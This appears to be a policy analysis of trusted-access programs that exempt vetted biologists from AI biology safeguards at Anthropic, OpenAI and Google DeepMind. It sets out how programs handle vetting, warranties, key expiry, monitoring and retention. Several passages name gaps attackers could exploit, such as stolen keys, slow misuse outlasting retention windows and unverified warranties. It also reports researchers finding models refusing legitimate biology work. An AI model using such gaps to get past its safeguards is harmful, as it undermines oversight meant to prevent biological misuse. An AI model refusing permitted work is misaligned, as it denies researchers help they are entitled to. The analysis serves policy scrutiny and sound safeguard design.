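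The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic now uses to exempt biologists from safeguards, covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. On a 24-hour test of designing binders, Anthropic reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5, a cheaper model that the public can use with safeguards, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. By this one measure, a biologist with an exemption for Opus 5.5 gets a more capable model than Mythos 5.1, so counting only Mythos users would understate the size of the program.

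### The Life Sciences Verification Program, step by step

**Applying.** The program began by invitation. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor that quotes the Mythos 5.1 system card, calls it invite-only. In September, Anthropic said it had enrolled its first participants and expected to open enrollment soon. It also described trusted access as available to vetted individuals and organizations. By late November, it was telling life sciences researchers that they could apply. The November page refers to organizations, so it's unclear whether the postdoc could apply alone or would need her institute to apply.

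She may qualify more easily for one of the 10,000 free or discounted Claude subscriptions that Anthropic announced in *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026). That scheme has a similar audience, but Anthropic does not present it as a way around the biology safeguards.

Anthropic has described its vetting of biologists in general terms. Its 2025 process looked at whether an organization was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and had basic security. In November 2025 it added criteria on whether the applicant's work could substantially increase the risk of harm. The new program presumably keeps some version of these criteria. Neither the September announcement nor the November product page lists the documents an applicant must supply or explains how Anthropic treats work on dangerous pathogens.

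Anthropic says that it developed the program and enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. In the announcement, it doesn't name an agency or explain whether the government checks applicants, can veto them, or only advised on the design.

These roles would affect safety very differently. An agency that compared applicants with intelligence records might recognize a front company that Anthropic could not. If officials only helped design the program, Anthropic would vet applicants alone, using only the information a private company can get. Government checks would also have a drawback, because the reasons for an intelligence-based refusal are usually secret, and neither the applicant nor the public could tell whether the decision was sound.

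An approved user gets safeguards that Anthropic designed for professional research and development. All other safeguards stay in place, so approval doesn't also let a biologist write software exploits. Press reports in September described a standard grant, which covers a team, and a high-risk grant, which covers a single project and removes the life-science safeguards. The September announcement mentions only one set of safeguards, the professional ones.

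Splitting the grants in this way would be sensible. A team that designs antibodies could work without constant interruptions while a classifier still blocked the most dangerous requests, and only the few projects that need broader access would be exempt from that block. Tying the high-risk grant to a project would also give monitors a description to compare with the account's activity. If the project concerns a vaccine for one virus, questions about how another virus spreads through the air would stand out.

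According to the same press reports, Anthropic renews standard grants every year and high-risk grants every six months. Each renewal makes someone review the customer again. But if an approved researcher leaves, or a laboratory comes under new control, at a random point during the grant, the next renewal is on average six months away for a standard grant and three months away for a high-risk one. Even a novice could get the help they need before then. Renewal can limit how long a bad grant lasts, but monitoring has to catch any misuse before the next renewal.

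**Monitoring.** Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their requests to Mythos models and the models' answers for 30 days by default, so that it can monitor them for safety. This allows offline monitoring, but 30 days is short for detecting slow misuse. If an attacker spread his questions evenly over three months, Anthropic would never hold more than about a third of them at once, unless it had flagged some earlier and kept them longer.

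Drug companies often object to any such storage because their questions can reveal what they are working on. To address this, Anthropic began phasing in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in the fall of 2026. The customer stores the records in its own cloud infrastructure, where Anthropic's automated monitoring runs on them. Customers previously had to choose between monitoring and zero data retention, and this system is supposed to offer both.

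The drawback is that the customer, by default, does any human review of what the monitoring finds. In some cases that will work better than review by Anthropic, since a head of research knows whether a colleague's project exists. It works badly if the customer itself is misusing the model, and a company may hesitate to report its own employee for commercial reasons. A developer that relies on this system for exempt biologists needs to show that serious alerts reach someone outside the customer's organization.

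### How the cybersecurity program compares

Anthropic runs a parallel scheme for security professionals, whose work also sets off its classifiers, and documents it in much more detail. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page updated in October, describes three levels of access. Only the lowest, Defense Access, is open to individuals. Red Team Access, named for testers who attack systems with the owner's permission, and Specialized Access are for organizations.

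An organization applies once through an online portal, and its administrators then assign seats to staff. The organization must identify itself and the person applying, describe its security work, and attest to the security controls that its level requires. This attestation is the applicant's own formal statement, so it is weaker evidence than an inspection. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days.

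Until December 15, 2026, customers with Defense Access must use multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code, and their API keys expire every seven days. After that date, they must use phishing-resistant authentication and stop using API keys. Anthropic recommends that the customer's software instead prove its identity to get short-lived credentials, which leaves no permanent secret to steal.

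The following table compares these rules with what Anthropic has said about the biology program in its September announcement, on the Mythos 5.2 product page and in its one-sentence summary.

| | Cyber Verification Program | Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organizations, plus individuals at the lowest level | Life science professionals; unclear whether they can apply alone |
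| Evidence from applicants | Identity details, description of the work, attestation to security controls | Not stated |
| Time to a decision | Usually within seven business days, as a target | Not stated |
| Logins and keys | Multi-factor authentication; keys that expire in seven days, then none | Not stated |
| US government's part | Helps review every organization at the highest level | Partner in developing the program and enrolling the first participants |
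| Grounds for refusal | Five published | Not stated |
| Ending a grant | Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw it | Not stated |
| Data retention | Required, with a temporary exception for some customers | 30 days by default, with no temporary exception named |

Some of the difference arises because a help page for applicants contains more rules than a model announcement, and because the biology program is newer. But the rules on logins would be just as useful in biology, where a stolen API key also gets someone past the classifiers. Under a seven-day limit, a thief who copies a key can use it for a week at most. That would interrupt a novice who needs months of help, but not an intruder who can get into the customer's systems and take each new key.

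Anthropic has disclosed that its cyber customers' keys expire in seven days, and the rule works even though attackers can read it. The company could publish the same kind of rule for biologists without much risk, which also weakens the case for keeping all its biology rules secret on safety grounds.

Anthropic's list of reasons for refusing cyber applicants is another example. Anthropic considers whether the applicant's main business is defense, whether it can verify the applicant's identity, and what level of access the applicant wants. It also considers the legal environment, including the risk that somebody could divert the model's capabilities or compel the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A similar list for biology would have to cover other questions, such as which pathogens an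 applicant handles and who supervises the laboratory. A small gene-therapy company could use it to judge roughly how likely it is to be approved.

The cyber rules also cover work for third parties, which will be a problem in biology too. An approved security company may use the model on its own code but needs separate approval to use it for a client. The client may then receive only finished work, such as a report, and may never prompt the model or see its raw output. Contract research laboratories do much of the drug industry's experimental work, so an approved laboratory could easily give indirect access to clients Anthropic has never vetted. If Anthropic does not already have such a rule for biology, it could adapt this one.

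The biology program looks stricter than the cyber program on data retention. Until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is available, Anthropic lets eligible cyber customers who already have zero data retention keep it for Mythos 5.2. It mentions no such exception for life scientists.

The cyber exception works differently on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to Claude. Anthropic normally requires that people can review the alerts its automated monitoring raises. Bedrock doesn't support this yet, so the company admits only Bedrock customers it already trusted enough to exempt from data retention. These customers may use the looser model without the usual human review. Anthropic has presumably judged them to be low-risk, but it is relying on that earlier trust instead of the monitoring that could show whether the trust was justified. Allowing the same thing in biology would undercut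 the claim that monitoring makes up for missing classifiers.

### Whether the sufficiency claim covers approved biologists

Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested how much the model could help with chemical and biological weapons. It used expert red-teaming, automated tests and a tabletop exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts to see whether the model could match human specialists. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 but did not reach the next risk tier in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It therefore released the model with the same safeguards as Mythos 5, which it says "restrict access to research biology capabilities." The system card, as quoted by IntuitionLabs, uses similar wording and describes the safeguards as expanded.

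An approved biologist, however, joins the program to get research biology capabilities. The sufficiency claim could still cover her if the restriction consists of limiting who gets these capabilities. The vetting would then be one of the safeguards, and the claim would be only as strong as the vetting. But the restriction could also mean the classifiers that apply to everyone else, including Mythos customers approved for cybersecurity. The life sciences program would then be an exception to the safeguards, and Anthropic would need a separate argument that the exception is safe. In the announcement, Anthropic explains why the model is below the next tier but gives no evidence on how well its vetting or its monitoring of approved users works.

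The first reading fits the policy better, because the 2026 version lists access controls for trusted users among its safeguards. But that item alone is a much weaker requirement than the 2025 criterion of equivalent assurance, since Anthropic could meet it with access controls of any kind.

Anthropic dropped or replaced a lot of detailed wording when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its policy page summarizes the three later versions, up to version 3.3 in May, and none of the changes described there concerns trusted users. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the threat that Anthropic worries about.

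Anthropic now recommends an industry-wide standard that covers the overall risk of catastrophe, so an argument that meets it has to include the risk from exempt users and from the number of exemptions. This is arguably better than the old standard of equivalence, which compared exempt customers with ordinary ones. Anthropic could in principle have met that standard while both groups were unsafe.

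But a general standard is easier to meet with general claims. In 2025 a reader could compare the criterion for trusted users with the evidence Anthropic offered and see that a step was missing. Now a reader has to work out how much of the overall argument depends on vetted access, and Anthropic can mention the program without comparing it with the safeguards it replaces. The standard also refers to individuals and small teams, while the state programs that Anthropic warned about in August have many more people and far more money.

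The most detailed outside check on the biology argument came months before Anthropic enrolled anyone in the Life Sciences Verification Program, so it could not evaluate how the program works in practice. In that check, SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, reviewed the chemical and biological section of the February 2026 Risk Report, as Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS* noted.

### The missing numbers

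Anthropic refers to the program's "first participants" in its September announcement and to "a set of vetted organizations" on its November product page, but gives no number of participants in either. It also gives no count of applications, approvals, refusals or withdrawn grants in those two sources or on the cyber program's help page.

Anthropic doesn't treat every figure on access as sensitive. When it expanded Project Glasswing, it announced that about 150 new organizations in more than fifteen countries would join, and its February Risk Report gave numbers of exempt users. An attacker would learn very little from an equivalent figure for biologists in the new program.

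The number of refusals would be especially informative. Suppose that 200 organizations had applied and Anthropic had approved 198. Either nearly all the applicants were suitable, perhaps because Anthropic had invited them, or the vetting was lenient. If it had approved 40, an outsider would know that the reviewers turn people away, though not whether they turn away the right ones. The number of withdrawn grants would show whether monitoring ever changes a decision. If that number were zero, readers would also need to know how many alerts people had reviewed to interpret it.

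In its September announcement, Anthropic does not explain whether customers with biology exemptions from before the program had to go through the new vetting. The exemptions in the February report include up to 10,000 at one life sciences company. Organizations already in the cyber programs didn't have to reapply. They keep their existing access under their existing terms, and Anthropic moves them to the new levels for newer models. If it carried over the biology exemptions in the same way, its largest known group of exempt life scientists may not yet have gone through the new vetting.

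## How does OpenAI vet biology users?

OpenAI runs four trusted access programs in biology, which differ in who can apply and in how much the model will answer once a user has access. The company has put the application form and legal terms for one of them online, including what applicants must promise. It explains in its safety framework why it can count these programs as safeguards.

### What OpenAI has to establish before release

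OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company show, before it releases a model rated High in biology, that its safeguards against malicious users are sufficient by establishing that "all plausible known vectors of enabling severe harm are sufficiently addressed." A vector is a route to the harm, such as a terrorist using the model to work out why a step in making a weapon keeps failing. As written, the framework allows trust-based access to cover a route without robustness or usage monitoring.

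Much then depends on the word "sufficiently," which OpenAI does not define. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post about the 2025 version, calls the misuse safeguards "fine directions" but says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice."

OpenAI's procedure for choosing safeguards could make "sufficient" more precise. For each safeguard, the company has to choose a measure of how well it works and a threshold the result must meet. A classifier might have to block 99% of a set of known attacks, for example, and a vetting process might have to approve no more than one in 50 applications that testers submit for invented organizations. OpenAI's framework sets no thresholds for safeguards, and its examples for trust-based access do not include a test with fake applicants.

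OpenAI's standard for sufficient safeguards can also change. In applying it, the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. A looser vetting process could therefore count as sufficient later even if OpenAI's own model had not changed.

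OpenAI is rewriting the framework but has kept using the same levels. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity.

### From ChatGPT agent to GPT-6 Astra

The first model OpenAI treated as High in biology was ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on the web for a user. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says the company "activated robust safeguards" when it released the agent in July 2025. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a help page that refers to the agent's system card, OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. At that stage, it offered a less restricted service only to a few vetted institutions.

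OpenAI relied much more heavily on trusted access in June 2026, when it released GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in the life sciences. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and treats trusted access as "the primary safeguard." It also chose not to use the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its widely available models. Besides vetting users, OpenAI relies on training the model to refuse malicious requests, on monitoring and enforcement, and on security requirements in customers' contracts. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approved this plan and found that it "sufficiently mitigates the associated risks of severe harm."

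In the framework's terms, this sufficiency claim depends mostly on trust. OpenAI deliberately gave up some robustness by letting the model answer difficult biology questions that its general model might refuse. Without real-time blocking, its monitors will usually find misuse only after the customer has the answer. That may be soon enough to stop a novice who needs weeks of help, but too late to stop a trained virologist who might need only a few answers.

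OpenAI says it monitors for signs of weapons work, unauthorized access and use outside the customer's approved purpose. It uses automated classifiers, signals about the account or organization, information from the customer and, "where available," review by specialists. The process depends on how the customer has set up the service and what information OpenAI has. This suggests that OpenAI can see less of some customers' activity than of others', but the company doesn't say which customers. If it finds a problem, it can ask the customer for information, narrow the access or revoke it. It can also ban accounts for confirmed malicious cyber activity.

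Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions on the biorisk knowledge test, while its predecessor, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, refused 1.8%. This may be because OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse, but built GPT-Rosalind-6 from Astra's weights without further training.

These percentages cover only direct questions, so they don't show how often a determined user could get an answer by rephrasing. A low refusal rate is not a fault in itself, since a vaccine researcher may need the knowledge the test covers.

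Most of the other numbers in the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 system card describe what the model can do. It scored 63.2% on a test of laboratory work, against 55.8% for GPT-5.5. In another test, the model has to pick which of five similar proteins binds to a target, and OpenAI would become concerned about biological risk if it answered 50% correctly. The company also corrects small errors in such figures. In October it lowered Astra's score on a SecureBio test from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra could search the web and the models it was compared with could not.

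The card's section on safeguards has no comparable figures. OpenAI does not report how many organizations applied, how many it refused, how often its monitors raised an alert, how quickly staff reviewed the alerts, or whether it has revoked anyone's access. The Safety Advisory Group may have seen such evidence in the internal safeguards report.

In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says that one model's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. This shows the direction of change, but readers can't work out what share of harmful activity still gets through without knowing the total.

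OpenAI also continues to change the safeguards on its public models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the system card, in which OpenAI reports that it adjusted what its two November models refuse after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well. Whenever OpenAI tightens the biology safeguards on its public models, more scientists need one of the routes for vetted users.

### Four routes for vetted users

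Besides checking the identity of some ordinary organizations and banning accounts for misuse, OpenAI runs four programs that loosen its safeguards for selected users.

| Route | Who can apply | What it unlocks | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Select institutions that have a service agreement with OpenAI | More detailed answers on dual-use topics | Answers associated with weapons or other acute risks |
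| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations whose research purpose fits their mission | Mainline models for approved biology work; the exact changes are not listed | Uses outside the approved application |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organizations with a legitimate life-science mission, good governance and control over access | A life-science model that refuses less | Malicious requests that would meaningfully help make a biological weapon |
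| Rosalind Biodefense | Teams building defensive tools, plus selected US government and allied partners | GPT-Rosalind, free of charge for sponsored developers | The same requests as for GPT-Rosalind; dangerous gain-of-function research is not an approved use |

The special access program is the hardest for outsiders to enter. An institution must have a service agreement before it can request the application from its OpenAI account representative. OpenAI then reviews biosafety, security and the intended use, among other things. It has since opened other access routes with public application forms, but the help page doesn't explain how the special access program relates to them.

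OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is the application form for its mainline models, the general models that the public also uses. An organization can apply even if it has no OpenAI account. The company doesn't specify which restrictions it lifts, so the postdoc's institute could complete the application without knowing whether the model would then answer her question about viral surface proteins.

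GPT-Rosalind began in April 2026 as a preview for customers such as Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*. OpenAI opened it to eligible organizations worldwide on September 11. Infobae describes further limits on the latest version. It is not available in ChatGPT's ordinary chat tab, and customers need separate approval to use it through the API. In enterprise workspaces, it is off by default during a two-week preview for administrators. Customers must also have a qualified person review the model's output before it informs an experiment, a publication or an important decision. This review mainly protects against the model's mistakes, since a malicious expert could do it himself.

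On its mainline form, OpenAI refers organizations that need its "most bio-capable models" to GPT-Rosalind. But GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as Astra, so the main difference between the two routes now seems to be how much OpenAI lets the customer ask. OpenAI is deciding how far to trust each customer, and its public criteria for the two routes are quite similar.

The fourth route dates to May 29, according to Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*. OpenAI sponsors developers who build tools for uses such as detecting outbreaks early, and separately gives access to government partners. The first partners included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. OpenAI says it briefed the White House and several federal agencies on its approach (Buntz, 2026).

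OpenAI invites academics, nonprofits and small companies to apply to its *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, and accepts qualified applicants from any country. Applicants describe their project, budget and plans for sharing the results, and answer questions on biosecurity and access controls. OpenAI says it can't give detailed feedback to those it turns down because of the "quantity of applications", but it doesn't publish the number.

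OpenAI gives priority in this program to projects with a clear plan for sharing their results. That is sensible for a tool that models how an epidemic spreads. It could be a problem for work such as that of Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, another early partner, which plans to use GPT-Rosalind partly to characterize emerging biological threats, because some results may be dangerous to publish. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) does exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, which covers certain experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. The exclusion also covers planning and troubleshooting such research.

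OpenAI reviews government applicants somewhat differently. The business verification and compliance screening it describes in the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 system card are for non-government applicants. This is reasonable for catching impostors, since an agency is easier to identify than a startup. It does little about insiders, though. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people.

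### The application form, clause by clause

OpenAI's form for the mainline models starts with four requirements. The application must be accurate and complete. OpenAI must be able to verify the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply on the organization's behalf. The research purpose must fit the institution's mission. The applicant must be willing to supply more documents before and after approval.

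The legal terms come next, in an addendum to the customer's contract. In clause 2, the customer "represents and warrants" that its answers are "true and correct in all respects." This means the customer states them as facts that OpenAI can rely on and promises that they are true, with legal consequences if they aren't. The customer must also report material changes. A false answer or an unreported change is a material breach, which normally allows the other side to end a contract.

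Clause 3 restricts the customer to legitimate, beneficial research that its institution has authorized and its approved application describes. OpenAI's broad list of possible uses includes drug and vaccine development, genomics, laboratory support, biosafety work, regulatory compliance and supervised teaching. The clause doesn't exclude any pathogen or technique by name, so in practice the limit is the customer's own description of its work. A monitor can notice when a laboratory that said it studies antibody responses to one influenza strain asks about something else, but almost any question about a virus will fit a description like "infectious disease research."

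Clause 4 contains the main safety commitments, which the customer makes by checking boxes. The customer warrants that it has policies on misconduct and ways to report it, such as an anonymous channel. It also warrants that it has baseline controls against insider risk, meaning the danger that its own staff misuse their access, and a named person who is responsible for insider threats and oversees use of the program. OpenAI's examples of insider-risk controls include regular access reviews, dividing sensitive duties between people, and background checks "where appropriate." Because these are only examples, an institution that runs no background checks could honestly check the box.

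The customer must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual misuse or unauthorized access. That deadline is short compared with the weeks of help a novice would need, but the 24 hours start only when the customer suspects something.

Clause 5 allows OpenAI to suspend or end access without a refund whenever it thinks this necessary, or to demand more documents and add conditions. Clause 6 requires the customer to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that violated the terms, unless the customer is a government body legally barred from agreeing to this. Clause 7 allows OpenAI to change the terms by posting an update.

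The person who submits the form declares that the answers are accurate "to the best of my knowledge and belief" after reasonable inquiry. The institution's warranty in clause 2 has no such qualification. A professor can't know everything about how a university handles access, so the institution takes on the risk that an answer is wrong.

### What OpenAI says it checks

OpenAI describes far fewer checks of its own. For the mainline models, it requires a verifiable identity but doesn't explain how it verifies it. For GPT-Rosalind, the person submitting the form must complete a government ID check and provide basic business information, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. The 5.5 system card also lists business verification and compliance screening, which are meant to confirm that applicants are authentic and to keep out unsuitable ones. Compliance screening usually involves comparing names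 against sanctions lists.

The company also "reviews" the applicant's mission, proposed use, governance and control over access. It doesn't say whether its staff only read the application or also look for outside evidence, for instance by contacting the institution's biosafety committee. After approval, the customer must limit access to people who need it and remove those who no longer do. OpenAI says it "seeks to monitor" for failures to maintain these controls, but doesn't mention inspections or audits.

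### Why a warranty is different from a verified fact

A warranty is weak evidence that an applicant isn't an impostor, because a liar will give it as readily as an honest applicant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 applicants is an attacker posing as a research company, and that 95% of honest applicants and all attackers say yes when OpenAI asks whether they have controls against insider risk. About one in 950 of the applicants who say yes is then an attacker, so the question has not helped.

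Suppose instead that OpenAI checks company records, calls the laboratory and asks its biosafety officer to confirm the project. If 95% of honest applicants pass and only 10% of attackers do, then about one in 9,500 of those who pass is an attacker. The improvement comes entirely from the difference in pass rates. OpenAI could estimate that difference by submitting fake applications to its own reviewers.

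Warranties are more useful with institutions that are honest but careless. If a university's lawyers have to sign a statement that someone is responsible for insider threats, the university may appoint such a person for the first time. Warranties also apply for as long as the customer is in the program, whereas an ID check only establishes who the applicant was on one day. If a warranty turns out to be false, OpenAI has a clear reason to cut off access without having to prove misuse.

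The legal consequences would hardly deter someone planning a mass-casualty attack. The indemnity in clause 6 doesn't help much either, since almost no laboratory could pay for what OpenAI's framework defines as severe harm.

The two kinds of evidence also depend on each other, since a warranty is only useful if the customer exists and has something to lose, which identity and business checks can establish. Together, they support the statement that a real institution has accepted responsibility for its users. They don't show that the institution's controls on its own staff work, and in a large company the person who poses the risk may be an employee who has never seen the form. OpenAI's framework needs something closer to evidence that those controls work, because its claim is about how the people who get access will behave.

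Applicants agree to supply documents on request throughout the access period, so OpenAI could check some of their promises, for example by asking for the record of their latest access review. It hasn't published how often it makes such requests or what customers send back.

### Scientists with no institution to sign for them

The requirement for an institution shuts out some researchers. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, scientists complain that the public models block their work and that they can't qualify for an exemption. The researcher who started the thread left Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, working overnight in August and found that it had stopped with a notice about biological research, suggesting that eligible researchers apply for trusted access.

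A virologist in Taiwan wrote that the model had refused a question about whether the acidity inside cells changes during enterovirus infection. The virologist pays for a personal account because the university has no budget for an institutional one. An immunology doctoral student in the United States reported being limited in about half of their work, and could not apply as an individual despite having already given OpenAI an ID. Another user wrote that administrative or financial reasons often prevent small laboratories from getting enterprise subscriptions.

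These reports come from people annoyed enough to post, and nobody has confirmed who they are or exactly what they asked. Such anecdotes can't show how common the problem is. But their account of the eligibility rules is consistent with the form, which requires applicants to have the authority to act for an organization.

Organizations without an OpenAI account can apply, so the lack of an institutional account that the virologist describes shouldn't be decisive for the mainline models. It may be harder to find an official who will sign warranties and an indemnity for a whole university so that one researcher can use a chatbot. A laboratory of four people would also struggle to divide sensitive duties or appoint someone to watch for insider threats.

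Two of OpenAI's other arrangements help some of these people. The biodefense program accepts academics from any country, but only for defensive projects. Infobae also mentions a plan for academic laboratories at US universities, which might help the doctoral student but not the virologist.

On its help page, OpenAI defends its strictness as "a conservative approach that prioritizes safety in dual-use cases." Yunyun Wang, who leads its life-science products, told reporters that limiting GPT-Rosalind was meant to maximize use while reducing the potential for misuse, according to Axios. An OpenAI spokesperson said in a TIME article, relayed by Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хора?*, that trusted access lets the company give vetted users more capable systems sooner. In the same article, James Diggans, who oversees biosecurity policy at the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, said it was frustrating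 for researchers when chatbots refuse questions such as which mutations make COVID spread more easily, but he thought refusing was the right decision.

There is a good safety argument for dealing only with institutions. They can supervise a researcher, investigate a complaint and dismiss someone, whereas nobody can report misuse of a personal account. A list of publications shows that an applicant is skilled, but skill makes a malicious person more dangerous. Admitting individuals would also add many users, each with a small chance of misusing their access.

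The doctoral student proposed vetting individuals yearly with a background check, proof of working in biology, an automatic search for publications and a questionnaire. OpenAI could verify most of this itself, so in one respect it would be better evidence than an institution's warranty about its own controls. The student conceded that background checks are easier for US citizens, so the virologist in Taiwan might still be left out.

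Excluding these researchers may also reduce safety. One person in the thread asked whether there was a way to bypass the blocks to get a manuscript proofread. The virologist felt forced to switch to other AI services, which may have weaker safeguards. Two posts are very weak evidence, but they describe the frustration that Anthropic, in its 2025 report, expected exemptions to relieve.

A developer could admit individuals to a limited tier and still require an institution for its most permissive access. Anthropic does this in cybersecurity, where individuals can apply for the lowest of three tiers. OpenAI does not explain on its application pages why it has no such tier for biologists.

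## What do Google DeepMind and other developers disclose about vetted access?

Google DeepMind also gives "trusted researchers" its latest AI systems to help them design vaccines and other countermeasures, according to *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026). This announcement has none of the detail of OpenAI's application form. In it, the company refers would-be partners to a longer update but doesn't explain who qualifies, how to apply, or whether the researchers' version of Gemini, its main family of models, refuses fewer requests than the public one.

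Whether trusted access lifts refusals matters most for safety. Google could let the postdoc try a new Gemini model a few weeks early, with every refusal in place, and reasonably call that trusted access. It could also switch off whatever blocks her question about viral surface proteins. Early access gives an attacker little that he couldn't get by waiting for the public release, but an exemption from refusals gives him help that the public never gets.

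### How Google's framework treats a small release

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the company's capability threshold for biology. A model reaches it if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threat to add to the expected harm "at severe scale," compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026 the company added a lower level, for help that could lead to significant but not severe harm.

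Once a model reaches either level, Google DeepMind builds safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and releases the model to outsiders only if an internal "governance function" accepts that risk. At the higher level, the reviewers also need a safety case, an argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The safety case serves much the same purpose as Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards reports.

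Google DeepMind lists "user verification" and "account moderation" among the safeguards it may use, so these controls can count toward its claim that its safeguards are sufficient, but they aren't required. Its framework has no rule for lifting biology safeguards for vetted users and no criterion like Anthropic's 2025 one of equivalent assurance.

Google DeepMind normally assesses whether a new frontier model has reached a dangerous level before first releasing it outside the company. A footnote lets it skip that assessment for "low-risk external deployments," such as a release to a small number of trusted testers, if the governance function first judges that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached that level. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Google puts access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners in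 this low-risk category.

On a charitable reading, the reviewers assume the worst about the model and ask whether it would still be safe to give these particular people access. This is sensible for a handful of known collaborators, but the judgment then depends almost entirely on who they are, and the company's framework gives no standard for vetting them.

It also doesn't define "small," although the number of partners greatly affects the risk. Google DeepMind said in July that it had built more than 15 biosecurity partnerships over the past year. Its access program for cybersecurity, called Fairwind, has 650 partners, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. If each partner independently had a 0.1% yearly chance of a compromise (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be 1.5% among 15 partners and 48% among 650. A biology program could grow from 15 partners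 to 650 without exceeding any limit the company has stated.

The framework also does not name the governance function. It may be Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026). However, approving a model for launch is a different decision from approving a laboratory as a user, and the forum might never review individual partners. In Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentator calls the framework's one-paragraph governance section thin and notes that the company still relies on its own judgment with limited external accountability.

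Google DeepMind requires its safeguards against misuse only for external releases. For its own staff, it says background checks and access restrictions are enough. It defines an internal release as one restricted to Google employees, so it is unclear whether giving a model to contractors who rate its answers would count as internal or external. Anthropic's contractors were in a similar gap until April 2026.

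### What the Gemini 4 reports add

On September 30, 2026, Google released its Gemini 4 Argon model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Google said it had designed the model to refuse requests that could help someone develop biological weapons, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Two weeks later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that everyone could use it.

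The mitigations part of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on account enforcement and trusted access, alongside others on training and on safeguards that act while the model is running. Google evidently counts vetted access among the model's protections. The only program with its own heading in the trusted access section is Fairwind, which is for cybersecurity. The section takes up about two pages of the report, which has 217 according to thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

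In a later part, Google evaluates its safeguards against misuse. Judging by the headings, it tests how well they cover dangerous requests and resist jailbreaks, for both cyber and CBRN risks. None of these headings concerns a test of vetting. As at Anthropic and OpenAI, the measured evidence is about what the model will answer.

These protections matter more when the model is more dangerous. In July, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios that its models had not yet reached a critical level and that the company would not launch one that had without appropriate mitigations. But thezvi reports that Google's assessment of Argon "cannot rule out various thresholds," so King's answer may be out of date.

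Google publishes vetting rules for cybersecurity. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company runs background checks on applicant organizations to verify their security history and examine their record of ethical operations. Partners must use phishing-resistant logins for each user. They may give access only to their internal security, incident response or penetration testing teams, and must track which employees use it and how. They may not share or resell access.

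Most of this would carry over to biology. A university could limit access to one named laboratory instead of a security team, and the background check could look at its past biosafety violations. Google would still have to decide which pathogens and techniques to allow, since Fairwind's published terms contain nothing comparable.

Google's vetted users can also get a model before the public can read the case for its safety. The Argon report is dated October, but the first experts had the model on September 30. In late October, Google offered Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected cybersecurity experts. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list that runs to November 5, has no entry for Carbon. Google may well have finished its internal review before giving either model to anyone, but it publishes its safety case in time for general release, which is too late for outsiders to question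 it before vetted users get the model.

The Irish Times counts Google DeepMind among the companies with trusted access programs. The company gives access to biologists it trusts, but doesn't set out the rules for this in its framework or its July announcement.

If a developer has no trusted access program, its biology safeguards apply to every customer, so its claim that they are sufficient doesn't need to cover exempt users. If it exempts some users under private rules, the claim depends partly on decisions that outsiders can't see. Google could clarify which case applies to it by stating whether trusted researchers get a version of Gemini that refuses less.

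### Access agreed with a government

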